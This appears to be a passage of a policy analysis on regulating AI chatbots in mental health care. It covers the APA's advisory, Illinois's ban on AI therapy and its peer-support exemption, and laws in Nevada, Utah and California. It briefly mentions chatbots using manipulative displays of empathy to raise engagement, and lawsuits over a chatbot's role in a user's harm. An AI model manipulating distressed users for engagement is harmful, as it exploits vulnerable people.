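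To prevent dependency, the Association wants developers to remind users to take breaks, limit what the AI remembers and make it seem less human. It also asks policymakers to restrict "manipulative displays of empathy designed to increase engagement". However, a chatbot that forgot a user's bereavement between conversations would be less useful to that user, as well as less likely to foster dependency. Kai, the chatbot in the large Israeli trial, remembered earlier conversations. The Association calls for trials that compare chatbots with established treatments instead of waiting lists, and these could also test whether the restrictions reduce the benefits.

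The advisory excludes tools that professionals use in their own practice. The Association has separate guidance for those tools, in which it asks psychologists to put patients' safety first, protect privacy and remain competent in using AI, according to a summary in Ethical Psychology's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025). Neither document fits software like HAILEY well, because the support seeker never talks to it and the volunteer who uses it is not a psychologist.

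### What the Illinois law forbids

Illinois wrote a similar distinction into law on 1 August 2025, when the state's General Assembly bill *HB1806* (2025) became the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Only licensed professionals may now provide or advertise therapy to the public there, and a company that offers AI therapy without a licensed professional can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for some tasks if they take full responsibility for its use.

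| What a therapist might use AI for | Position under the Illinois Act |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about logistics | Allowed |
| Keeping records and therapy notes | Allowed, with the client's written consent if AI is used on recorded or transcribed sessions |
| Producing treatment plans or recommendations | Forbidden unless the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | Forbidden |
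| Communicating therapeutically with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". Legislators therefore reserved expressed empathy for people, at least within therapy, without having to decide whether AI can feel it.

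Besides banning replacement, the rules let AI help a therapist only with tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication. A therapist who used HAILEY to reword a message to a distressed client would therefore probably break the law, even if she checked every word. The Swedish trial's arrangement, in which AI wrote feedback and a psychologist approved it, looks legally doubtful for the same reason. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states would also prevent a therapist from using software that flags suicidal messages, which Sharma and colleagues consider a safeguard.

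The Act may not cover the most widely used chatbots. It exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy", and HeplerBroom, a law firm, advises providers of self-help AI not to claim to offer therapy. The maker of a general chatbot that is never presented as a therapist could therefore argue that the Act does not apply. In Mental Health UK's poll, 66% of those who used chatbots for their mental health used general ones such as ChatGPT, and 29% used specialised ones such as Wysa. The law may restrict the products that researchers have tested in trials more than the chatbot named in most of the lawsuits. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for clinical research, which suggests that some legislators think the Act restricts research too much.

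### Why peer support is exempt

The Act does not apply to peer support, which it defines as services in which people with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use offer "encouragement, understanding, and guidance without clinical intervention". A peer supporter in Illinois may therefore use AI to write a more empathic message, while a licensed psychologist probably may not. Sharma and colleagues defend a similar position.

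But the legislators don't appear to have reached it by comparing risks. The Act's stated purpose includes "respecting individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based mental health support", and it exempts religious counselling alongside peer support. Without an exemption, a law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals might have threatened ordinary support groups, even those that used no computers. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that AI-assisted peer support is safe.

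The Act protects people who seek peer support less than it protects therapy clients. It requires a client's consent before AI helps with notes on a recorded session, and it makes what the client says to the therapist confidential. It gives neither protection to people who post on peer-support platforms, although people disclose suicidal thoughts there too. They also may not learn that AI helped write the replies they receive.

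The definition also creates some odd boundaries. A student volunteer who has never had a mental health problem does not clearly count as a peer supporter. AI alone can't qualify, because it has no lived experience, but the Act doesn't specify how much of a message the peer must write. If a company paid people with a history of depression to press "send" on hundreds of AI replies an hour, it could argue that it was running a peer-support service, even though AI would have almost entirely replaced the peers.

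Extending the full Act to volunteers would be worse than leaving them out, since few of them could get a licence. It would be better to give the platform a few duties, such as telling users that volunteers may use AI, giving volunteers a quick way to reach someone trained when a person is in danger, and having people regularly read a sample of the messages. The American Psychological Association already recommends this kind of human audit for chatbots.

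### Other ways to draw the line

Nevada, Utah and California also passed laws that year. Nevada's resembles the Illinois Act. It bars companies from offering AI programmed to do the work of a licensed mental health professional, but lets professionals use AI for administrative tasks. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies may do with users' information. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots whether or not anyone calls them therapy. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

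Utah's approach addresses deception but does little about bad advice, because users who know they are talking to AI can still follow its suggestions. California's addresses the most dangerous moments, but a referral may not be enough, as the dispute over Raine's conversations shows. Illinois and Nevada avoid both problems for services that count as therapy, but they also exclude any chatbot that might have worked.

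Federal regulation depends largely on what a company claims its product is for. According to the American Psychological Association's advisory, wellness apps that make no medical claims are not regulated as medical devices, however people use them. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, and the American Psychological Association (2025) prepared a presentation for them.

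The attorneys general instead argue mainly that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, an argument Florida had already used in a suit in June 2026. This argument applies even to general chatbots that never claimed to offer therapy. But it works only after the event, and a company could partly answer it by making fewer claims about safety.

Utah and California aimed their laws at software that talks to the user, so neither law probably covers a volunteer who sends AI's words under her own name. California's requirement for a crisis procedure would be the easiest to adapt. A peer-support company could have the same duty whether a volunteer, AI or both wrote the reply, and the volunteer would not need a licence to answer a post about a bad week at work.
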